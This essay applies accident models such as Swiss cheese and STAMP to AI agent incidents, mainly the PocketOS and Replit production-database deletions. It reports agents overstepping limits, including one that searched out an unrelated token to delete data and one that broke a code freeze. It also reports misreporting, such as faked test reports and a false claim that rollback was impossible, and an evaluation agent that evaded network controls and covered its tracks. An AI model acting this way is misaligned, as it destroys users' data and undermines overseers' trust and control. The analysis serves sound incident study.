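# Systems-safety accident models applied to AI agent incidents

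## AI agents, accidents and what "went rogue" claims

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on real systems. It can edit files, run commands, query a database or send requests to another company's server. In 2025 and 2026 such agents deleted production databases and broke into outside websites, and the press often explained these events by saying that an agent "went rogue". Safety engineers have worked for decades on the more general problem of how systems of machines, software and people cause harm that nobody involved wanted. They use accident models, which are theories of how accidents happen. Investigators look for different things depending on which model they use, and this largely determines what they find.

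### How an agent acts

The language model in an agent takes in text and puts out text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does everything else. It supplies the model's instructions, tools, permissions and memory, and executes its actions. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies how to use it, such as a shell command that lists a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls,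 until the model returns a message with no tool call. When an agent deletes a file, therefore, the model writes the delete command and a program with the power to delete files runs it.

The user's sentence is often a small part of the prompt. Codex adds standing instructions for the particular model, definitions of the tools, any settings and project notes the user has written, and the name of the current folder. It also includes a text message telling the model which folders it may write to and when it should ask first. Codex backs up these permission rules with a sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, but the sandbox covers only Codex's built-in shell tool. External tools that a user connects have to enforce their own limits.

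Agents can also lose instructions during long sessions. A model can read only so much at once, so the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early on may not survive this. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had a similar problem in February 2026 with an agent called OpenClaw. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the contents of Yue's inbox. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. The account appears in *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cautionary tales from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

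An agent's credentials mostly come from its user. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, so it can reach the user's logins and any passwords or keys stored in files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other keys. Claude Code keeps snapshots that can reverse its edits to local files, but they can't reverse changes to a database or any other remote system.

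### One deleted folder, several investigations

In an invented case, an office manager asks an agent to "clear out the old export folders" because the shared drive is full. The agent lists the folders on the drive, deletes four that nobody has opened for a year and reports that it has freed 40 gigabytes. One of the four, `exports_old`, held the only copies of the firm's signed contracts.

It later emerged that the manager had started the session by typing "check with me before you delete anything", but the harness dropped that line when it summarised the conversation. Weeks before, tired of approving harmless commands, the manager had clicked "don't ask again". The agent ran under the manager's login, which gave it access to the entire drive. The firm's backup mirrored the drive, so it copied the deletion overnight.

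Real agents have deleted things their users may have wanted to keep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked several agents to tidy a folder of five files, one of which was the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. In a case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deleted branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

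In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that the traditional tools of safety engineering assume that accidents come from component failures, including human error. An investigator who shares that assumption will look for the part that broke, but the loss of the contracts has no obvious one. The command was valid, the login worked, and the backup copied the deletion, as a mirror is designed to do. Leveson argues that software in general rarely fails the way a valve does, and that it causes losses while doing exactly what its developers intended. An investigator who has to name a broken part anyway will probably name the model or the manager, because they were closest to the event. Leveson separates three levels of cause: the events, the conditions that produced them, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed. In the firm's case, the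 delete command belongs to the first level and the lost instruction to the second. The third might be that nobody at the firm was responsible for deciding what an agent could access or change.

In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when a hazard passes through weaknesses in successive barriers. A barrier is anything meant to stop a hazard from becoming a loss, such as a permission limit, a confirmation step or a backup. Investigators using the model would list every barrier between the request and the contracts, then ask why each one had a weakness and how long the weakness had been there.

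In STAMP, Leveson's own model, accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, not only from failed parts. An investigator would then ask who or what was responsible for ensuring that no sole copy was deleted, what each of them believed at the time, and what feedback could have corrected the error. The manager, for instance, still believed that the agent would check first.

In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. An investigator applying the theory would ask whether anyone could have foreseen how the summary, the login and the mirror would combine, and whether there was any slack that would have let someone step in. The theory fits a shared drive poorly, because a backup that kept last week's files would have saved the contracts.

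Just culture is more a policy on blame than a theory of causes. It protects people who make honest mistakes, so that they report them, but still holds people accountable for reckless conduct. It matters to the investigation because the manager may be the only person who remembers clicking "don't ask again", and may keep quiet if they expect to lose their job over it.

None of these models gives a complete picture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, recommends STAMP but warns that it will only ever represent part of a system. A more detailed analysis also makes it easier to mistake passing the analysis for being safe. There is little evidence about which model suits AI best. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents a framework based on STAMP and states that it was not compared with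 frameworks based on anything else.

The cases below are therefore ordered by the accident model that fits each one best, rather than by date. The 2026 deletion at the software company PocketOS comes before the July 2025 deletion at Replit.

### "The model went rogue"

Both the trade and popular press have described AI as going rogue. After OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, MacDonald (2026) wrote in Engadget that the agents "went rogue" (*OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The Daily Beast used similar wording in its headline, *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident*.

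As an explanation, "went rogue" places the cause in one component, the model. It suggests intent, since a rogue knows the rules and breaks them. It also implies that the remedy is a better model. In the case of the deleted folder, that would mean waiting for the next release and leaving the login, the lost instruction and the mirror unchanged.

The claim that an agent "went rogue" is weakest on intent. By March 2026, Anthropic's engineers had given four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and pursue the user's goal by steps the user would not have approved. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Someone may have planted hostile instructions in a file or web page that it reads. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. Only the last resembles going rogue, and the engineers said they did not currently see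 it in practice. The folder case is some mixture of overeagerness and mistake.

By the summer of 2026, some incidents fit less easily under those two headings. Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes one from a security evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Moody rejects "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that hides more important issues, but he is still plainly alarmed by the incident.

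Higgins (2026) goes further in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, arguing that the word "rogue" excuses OpenAI for incidents in which its agents hacked into government databases during routine data collection. The word implies "*independently* deciding to do something that was prohibited", and, according to Higgins, nothing suggested that OpenAI had prohibited its agents from hacking. That is a reasonable reading of those incidents, given what was public in September 2026, but it does not fit the agent at the Institute, which used the anonymity network Tor to get past network restrictions. Whether blaming the model excuses its maker also depends on who is speaking. A customer who loses data and says "the model did it" is accusing the maker, whereas a maker who says this about its own agents is not accusing anyone.

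There is something right in the claim, however, and it is possible to measure it. Qu and colleagues ran 500 harmless coding tasks, each with a trap in it, on different pairings of model and harness, and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the scope of the request. Three of the models went through all four harnesses:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
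| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

In the top row, the harness stays the same while the model changes, and the rates differ by as much as 15.9 percentage points. Models therefore vary in how readily they overstep, and swapping the model can help. In the first column, the model is always Sonnet 4.6, and its rate ranges from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. It would have looked very careful if tested only in OpenHands. Wording also affected the rate. On a smaller set of 76 tasks in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues removed only the paragraph that spelled out what the user had authorised, and Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

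*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, covered 10,000 runs with four harnesses and five models. The harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation in overstepping, the model for 21%, and the pairing of the two for 23%. These shares call for some caution because they depend on which harnesses and models were compared. Including a model that overstepped far more often than the others would have raised the model's share. The harness rankings also changed between studies. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study and the highest average in the second, which counted any unrequested change in the set of files and steered its runs towards the tasks most likely to cause trouble. The first study ran with approval prompts off, and the models in both date from early 2026 or before. The studies still support the modest conclusion that the rate at which an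 agent oversteps depends on the combination of model and harness, so a claim about the model alone leaves out at least half of the explanation.

The claim that an agent "went rogue" also leaves out everything beyond the harness. A reader who accepts it has little reason to ask why the manager's login gave access to the whole drive, why one command could permanently destroy something, or who was supposed to be watching. Some writers use the phrase and still raise such questions. ICAEW, for example, ties the risk of an agent "going rogue" to companies that have no policy on who monitors and owns their agents.

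### "The guardrails were never there"

The slogan for the opposite explanation, that the agent "didn't go rogue", came from the PocketOS case. *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (Priebe, 2026), a post on a law firm's blog, blamed the deletion on an overly powerful access key, a missing confirmation step, backups stored beside the live data and no human approval for irreversible commands. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security vendor Acalvio and so has an interest in the matter, told SecurityBuzz in *When Agents Decide to "Fix" It*, "The agent didn't go rogue. It guessed wrong with root access." PocketOS's founder had already described the loss as a failure of the industry's safety architecture.

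This account is much more useful to someone who has to prevent the next accident, because a firm can restrict a login's permissions the same day but cannot retrain the model. But it is also a causal claim, with gaps of its own. After any accident, one can name a barrier that would have stopped it, so "the guardrail was missing" is nearly always true and does not by itself explain why it was missing. Priebe also compares the agent to a contractor taking a foolish shortcut on a Friday afternoon and treats that behaviour as a fixed property of the technology, but the figures from Qu and colleagues show that it isn't fixed.

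Guardrails can also fail after they are put in place, although the slogan suggests they will hold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human approval, the guardrail people most often propose. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automatic replacement for these prompts, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. Even so, when an investigator finds that someone clicked "approve", the approval step may have provided little protection for a long time.

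## The PocketOS deletion and the Swiss cheese model

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the live production database that these firms depend on. At least five barriers should have stopped it. Some belonged to PocketOS, and the rest to the maker of the coding tool and the company that hosted the data. James Reason's Swiss cheese model suits the case because an investigator using it examines each barrier in turn.

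### The deletion and the recovery

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a widely used coding tool that served as the harness. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud company.

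The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate version of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, by Crane's account, set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. For that it needed an API token, which a program uses in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services, and Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database and, according to Crane, its backups.

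Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this should not have been possible. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When Crane published the account that weekend, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

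Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and Cooper said that Railway had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) gives the time as about an hour. Both figures cover only the restoration, and by then the live data had been missing for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as apparently restored in full.

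Crane later went through the session log and other files on camera with Sean Regan of the software company ServiceNow, according to the forum post *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* ServiceNow's written summary, *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, adds details about the rules and the token. ServiceNow sells software for governing agents and promotes it at the end of the summary, so the descriptions of what Crane showed are more reliable than the company's judgments. Leib had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either about their part in the deletion. Without Cursor's account, much less is known about the harness than about Railway's barriers.

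### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason developed the ideas behind the model in the book *Human Error* (1990) and gave the best-known short version in a British Medical Journal article, *Human error: models and management* (2000). The article contrasts two approaches to accidents. In the person approach, investigators look for carelessness or forgetfulness in whoever made the error. In the system approach, which Reason favoured, they assume that people will make errors and examine the conditions people work in and the defences around them.

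A hazardous system usually has several layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. James Reason compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment.

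The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. Reason's example was the operators at Chernobyl, who broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems. A latent condition is a weakness that existed long before the accident, often because of a decision by designers, managers or the people who write procedures. It can make errors more likely, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting hole in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason earlier called these "latent failures", but came to prefer "conditions" because the decision behind one need not have been a mistake.

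Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. People can swat mosquitoes one at a time, but more will come until someone drains the swamp. Investigators can rarely predict what form the next active failure will take, but they can find latent conditions in advance, which is the main practical reason to look for them.

At PocketOS, the active failure was the deletion command, although Reason was writing about people, so the definition has to stretch a little to cover an agent. Reason also classified unsafe acts by the person's mental state, separating mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong, from violations, where someone knowingly breaks a rule. The command could be either. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which would make the command a mistake, but it also listed rules it had broken. The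 agent's explanation is weak evidence of what produced the command, so the label is best left open. The latent conditions are easier to establish, because they were all in place on Friday morning before the agent started work.

### The five barriers

Cursor gave the agent standing instructions in every session, and PocketOS kept a file of project rules for it. According to ServiceNow, the project rules prohibited guessing and any destructive command the user had not requested. The rule quoted in Crane's post is narrower. It forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. The agent's command did not involve git, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a database, though its purpose clearly did.

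Better wording might have helped, but rules in a prompt restrain an agent only as far as the model follows them. CTO Advisor's *An AI Agent Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* makes the same point by calling a rule without enforcement "just a preference". There had also been warnings. Crane writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict agents, after an agent kept running commands despite an explicit order to stop. In its documentation, Cursor advertised guardrails that could block destructive commands, and its published advice stressed human approval for privileged operations. Crane's post doesn't make clear whether PocketOS had those features turned on. Without a statement from Cursor, outsiders can't tell whether an approval step failed or was never active.

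Railway and PocketOS shared responsibility for separating staging from production. Railway lets customers create separate environments so that an action in one doesn't affect another, and PocketOS decided how to use them. The agent's command named a volume but no environment. CTO Advisor asserts that staging and production shared a volume, but gives no source. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a Railway post from before the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab includes code that finds an instance of a volume by combining the volume's identifier with an environment's. One volume could therefore have instances in several environments, and a command that gave only the volume's identifier might have reached all of them. This would explain how a staging task destroyed production data, but Railway's account of the incident neither confirms it nor rules it out.

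Crane and Railway disagree most about the token's scope, meaning what it allowed its holder to do. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, with no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a customer could limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work needed.

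Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, and one limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But Crane needed a token for managing custom domains, presumably in production, and nothing in Railway's list restricts a project token to one kind of operation. A token for the production environment alone might still have been able to delete the production volume. Crane is therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited to one environment, but seems right that they could not be limited to one kind of operation.

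PocketOS was responsible for where it kept the token. ServiceNow reports that the token was in an ordinary file rather than a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and controls who can read them. CTO Advisor suggests that a dedicated secrets file, which most coding assistants can't read, might have helped, but admits this might not have been enough.

Railway was responsible for confirming deletions, and it had already built much of the process. According to Abdelwahab's earlier post, only administrators could delete a volume through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, and they had to pass two-factor authentication if their account used it. The system then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours before destroying anything, so that they could cancel. A reader of that post could reasonably have concluded that Railway had dealt with accidental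 deletion.

In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked whether the company would change anything after the incident. A reply, apparently from Railway staff, explained that the grace period had existed "for some time now" for dashboard deletions but did not apply to the API call the agent made. The API had no delay because companies run automated scripts against it and expect it to act immediately. That was a defensible choice when the callers were scripts that someone had written for a particular job. This illustrates Reason's point that a latent condition need not begin as a mistake.

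Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. An ordinary "are you sure?" prompt would have added little, since the agent could have answered it. Delaying the deletion works no matter who gives the command, as long as someone reads the warning email in time.

Railway and PocketOS shared responsibility for backups. Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane admits this was documented but argues that a copy stored alongside the original should not count as a backup. PocketOS had no recent copy anywhere else. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, whether or not the customer had set up backups. Abdelwahab also says the agent's command triggered a cascading deletion that made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.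 SecureWorld reports that the data was recovered from the disaster backups.

A sixth barrier, then, prevented a permanent loss, but it did not help the rental firms on Saturday morning. Crane did not know about it, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it would work.

### Independent and shared failures

Engineers stack barriers because multiplying small probabilities gives a much smaller one. Suppose five barriers each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely. The probability that a hazard gets past all five is then (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from PocketOS.

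Now suppose that one time in a hundred a shared cause defeats three of the five barriers at once. The hazard then has only two barriers left to pass, so these cases contribute 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.0001, to the probability of an accident. In the other ninety-nine cases, all five barriers fail independently, which contributes 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099. The total is 0.0001099, or about 1 in 9,000, which makes an accident about eleven times as likely as it was without the shared cause.

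Someone who tested the barriers separately would hardly notice the problem, because each of the three affected barriers now fails 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. They would find it only by asking what could defeat several barriers together.

The same arithmetic shows when an extra barrier is worth having. In the last two rows below, the sixth barrier also fails one time in ten when the shared cause is absent. The figures are rounded.

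| Barriers | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Five independent barriers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five barriers, with a shared cause that defeats three | 1 in 9,000 |
| The same five, plus a sixth that the shared cause does not affect | 1 in 90,000 |
| The same five, plus a sixth that the shared cause also defeats | 1 in 10,000 |

At PocketOS, the account-wide token undermined the separation of environments and the limits on token permissions, because it worked in every environment and for every operation. Railway's API undermined confirmation and backups, because the same call skipped the 48-hour delay and also deleted the customer's backups. An agent that used this token to call this part of the API therefore got past four of the five barriers in one step.

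The shared cause in the arithmetic occurs one time in a hundred, but the weaknesses at PocketOS were permanent. Any program that sent the same command with the same token would have had the same result on any day. Only the written rules remained as a barrier. Cursor's rules and PocketOS's rules are better counted as one barrier, because both depended on the same model following text in its prompt. With the illustrative figures, the chance of disaster once an agent was in this position was 1 in 10, not 1 in 100,000. That rate is plausible for an agent. Several of the model and harness pairings that Qu and colleagues tested overstepped at least that often, although the study counted every kind of overstepping and not only deletions.

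The disaster backups survived because they shared neither weakness. Railway stored them elsewhere, and the command did not reach them.

Railway's repairs removed part of the shared cause. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, as it does in the dashboard, and it also delays deleting the backups. It promised only to review how customers choose tokens. An agent that finds an account-wide token can still order a deletion, but the customer has two days to reverse it.

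### Objections to the Swiss cheese model

Critics often call the model linear, and Nancy Leveson groups it with accident models that describe a chain of events. The picture suggests a hazard travelling in a straight line through a fixed series of slices, but the PocketOS barriers had no such order. It also shows little of what people believed about the barriers. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News, and that belief helps explain why PocketOS had no recent backup of its own and left the token in an ordinary file. The missing backup can be drawn as a hole, but the drawing leaves out the belief and whatever might have corrected it.

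Others object that the model does not specify what the holes are. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann's *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000) raises this objection and responds with categories of failure for investigators of aviation accidents. Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002) adds that the analogy does not explain why the holes exist or how they come to line up. This is a serious weakness, because the model would lead an investigator to the overly broad token but not to the reason a customer had one. Explaining that took Railway's knowledge of its own setup process.

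Picturing defences as leaky slices may also encourage people to add more of them, a danger Reason recognised. *Human Error* discusses what the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called the fallacy of defence in depth, in which failures accumulate unnoticed because other defences compensate for them. Reason's later book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) has a chapter on dangerous defences, which are safeguards that themselves cause accidents.

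Railway's new deletion delay has already caused minor confusion. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletion commands were having no effect. The volumes were in the 48-hour waiting period and still appeared in the list, so the customer thought the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. The confusion did no harm, and the delay is still well worth having, but it is a new source of error. A person or an agent who misread the list in the same way might look for a more forceful method of deletion.

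The arithmetic implies that a sixth barrier adds almost no protection unless it fails for different reasons from the other five. A third set of written rules would have added little at PocketOS, because the same model would have had to follow them. An independent copy of the database with another provider would have been much more useful. Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that human approval can be a poor barrier even when it is independent of the model.

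Reason answered the critics in *Revisiting the Swiss Cheese Model of Accidents* (2006), a report he wrote with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol. They defended the model as a simple way to communicate how failures combine when a well-defended system breaks down. On this view, it is unfair to fault the model for leaving out detail that investigators should get from other methods. The defence carries some weight because Hollnagel had himself criticised models of this type. Justin Larouzee and Jean-Christophe Le Coze also defended the model in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), partly by arguing that it has more systems thinking behind it than its critics acknowledge.

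An aid to communication should at least mean the same thing to everyone, and there is some evidence that the Swiss cheese model doesn't. Thomas Perneger's *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) surveyed specialists in healthcare quality about what the slices, holes and other parts of the picture represented, and their answers varied considerably. Investigators can leave readers much less to interpret by naming each barrier, its owner and the reason it did not hold. Enthusiasts also tend to forget that, if the model is an aid to communication, an account of aligned holes presents an investigation's findings and does not replace the investigation.

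### What "rogue" hides and what the barriers leave open

In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and called an older part of the API that lacked delayed deletion. The phrase "rogue customer AI" places the cause on the customer's side, but the token's permissions and the missing delay were latent conditions, and Railway had designed both the API and the process that produced the token. Crane's post, by contrast, focuses on Cursor and Railway and gives much less attention to PocketOS's part in the incident, the stored token and the old backup.

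Listing the barriers makes it harder for any of the three companies to blame another for the whole accident. The list also shows that little of the accident required an AI agent. A thief with the token or an employee with a badly written script could have destroyed the same data through the same API call. Calling the agent "rogue" obscures this. Railway changed the API within days, and the change protects customers whichever model their agents use.

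The Swiss cheese model does not explain why the agent sent the command, because it takes the hazard as given. A credential mismatch is an ordinary obstacle, and the agent could have stopped and asked. Instead it searched for another credential and deleted a volume. The list of barriers also doesn't predict how often an agent would repeat that choice or indicate whether a different AI model would have behaved better.

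Commentators who blame the system around the agent tend to say little about the agent's own behaviour. CTO Advisor argues that a permissions failure should always end the task, which is sound advice for anyone building a harness but does not explain why this agent carried on. Abdelwahab attributes the behaviour to the agent being a "next word predictor", but that also describes the agents that stop and ask. ServiceNow goes furthest, stating that the model "didn't fail" and noting that it could recite the rules it had broken. That can't be right, because the token and the API allowed the deletion, so the written rules were the only barrier left, and they depended entirely on the model following them.

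The PocketOS agent also went looking for a token, whereas a hazard in Reason's model gets through because the holes happen to line up. Chance alignment therefore doesn't explain how the agent reached the weakness in the company's token storage. Multiplying fixed failure rates underestimates the risk when the hazard can search for holes, and does so even more when an agent tries one way around a barrier after another, as some did later in 2026.

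## The Replit deletion and accident analysis by control loops

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during what its user thought was a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrongly told the user that the data could not be recovered. Beliefs like these are central to STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model, and to CAST, the accident analysis method based on it, but they are hard to represent as holes in a barrier.

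### The freeze, the deletion and the rollback

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying to build a commercial app by "vibe coding", which means describing software in plain language and letting an AI write it. Replit, which advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", supplied the agent, hosted the app and stored its data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts on X. He was happy at first. He had a prototype within hours and didn't mind running up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. Then he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and lying about a unit test, a small automated check on one piece of code.

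Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, by telling the agent about it. The agent later admitted disregarding an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). On 18 July Lemkin posted that Replit had gone rogue during the freeze and deleted the entire database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025).

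SaaStr's account connects eleven warnings in capital letters with the freeze. The Register quotes the remark about these warnings right after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so some or all of the warnings may have been about invented data.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The next day he tried another freeze and posted that nobody could enforce one in an app like Replit. Seconds later, he saw the agent break the freeze.

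Some records of the incident are wrong about the recovery. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a deletion "without warning or rollback", and the AI-generated entry in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists permanent data loss. An analyst relying on these records would try to explain why there was no backup, when a backup existed and the agent had denied it.

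Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Within days the company began separating the development database from the one holding live data. It also improved its restore feature, gave the agent access to its documentation and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

### Safety as a problem of control

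In STAMP, a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about the result. The controller may be a person, a program or a management team. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the current state of the process and how that state can change. In the simplest example in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a thermostat's process model holds little more than the current temperature and the desired one. The thermostat turns on the heating, a sensor measures the result, and the reading updates the model. Air traffic control uses a much larger model in the same way.

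A safety constraint is a condition that the system must maintain to avoid a loss. Constraints begin at the level of the whole system, and designers then divide them among its parts. The book gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a certain level. If the designers cool it with a condenser, they create a new constraint: water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst goes into the reactor. If software operates the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Each constraint is now the responsibility of a part of the system that can enforce it. If no part had that responsibility, control would be inadequate even if every valve worked.

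The same loop repeats at higher levels. A manager controls operators through work instructions, and a regulator controls a company through standards and inspections. The manager may write good instructions that the operators ignore, and won't find out without feedback.

On this view, safety is a property of the whole system because it depends on how the parts interact, so testing each part separately cannot establish that the system is safe. Leveson therefore assesses risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, whereas barrier-based calculations start from the probability that each barrier fails.

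The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is Leveson's main example of an accident in which no part failed. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The two substances reacted, gas formed and the pressure rose. A protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, the plant's exhaust gas system, to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The operators added heat because they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was climbing.

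The protective devices worked as their designers intended until the vessels burst, and more reliable ones would have behaved the same way. An outdated belief about a catalyst could also be called a failure, which would make "no failed part" a matter of definition, but the distinction still helps investigators. They can replace a broken valve, but when the valve worked and the system was badly designed, they have to ask who designed the system, what they assumed, and whether anyone would have noticed when the assumption stopped being true.

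Leveson's book traces most accidents of this kind to a process model that did not match the process. The Mars Polar Lander's software wrongly registered a landing and shut down the descent engines too early. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring.

### Assembling the facts and the control structure

CAST turns this theory into a five-step investigation. According to Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook, the investigator assembles the facts, models the control structure, analyses each controller, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole and recommends changes. Analysts use a related method, STPA, to look for hazards before an accident. The public record on Replit consists mainly of Lemkin's posts, messages from the agent and short statements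 by the company. Leveson had similarly limited information about Moerdijk, where the accident report left readers to guess at some of management's reasons.

The first step covers the system, the loss, the hazards, the constraints and the events, without assigning blame. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare advise students to state a hazard as a condition of the overall system, not as the behaviour of one component. "Live data is open to changes its owner has not approved" is therefore a better statement of the hazard than "the agent deletes the database". A second hazard arose after the deletion, when the owner did not know how to get the data back.

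Each hazard gives a constraint:

- During a freeze, no change may reach live data unless the owner approves it.
- After a loss, the owner must quickly receive accurate information about what is gone and how to restore it.

Leveson's book gives a similar pair of constraints for Ontario's public water supply. The first is to keep the water clean, and the second is to limit the public's exposure if it becomes contaminated. The second kind of constraint matters in the Replit case because the loss turned out to be temporary, but the agent's false statement could have made it permanent.

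Replit's management is at the top of the control structure. It decides how the platform works, what the agent may do by default and which documents the agent can consult. It learns the results from its staff and customers. The next level is the platform, which includes the harness and stores the checkpoints that make a rollback possible.

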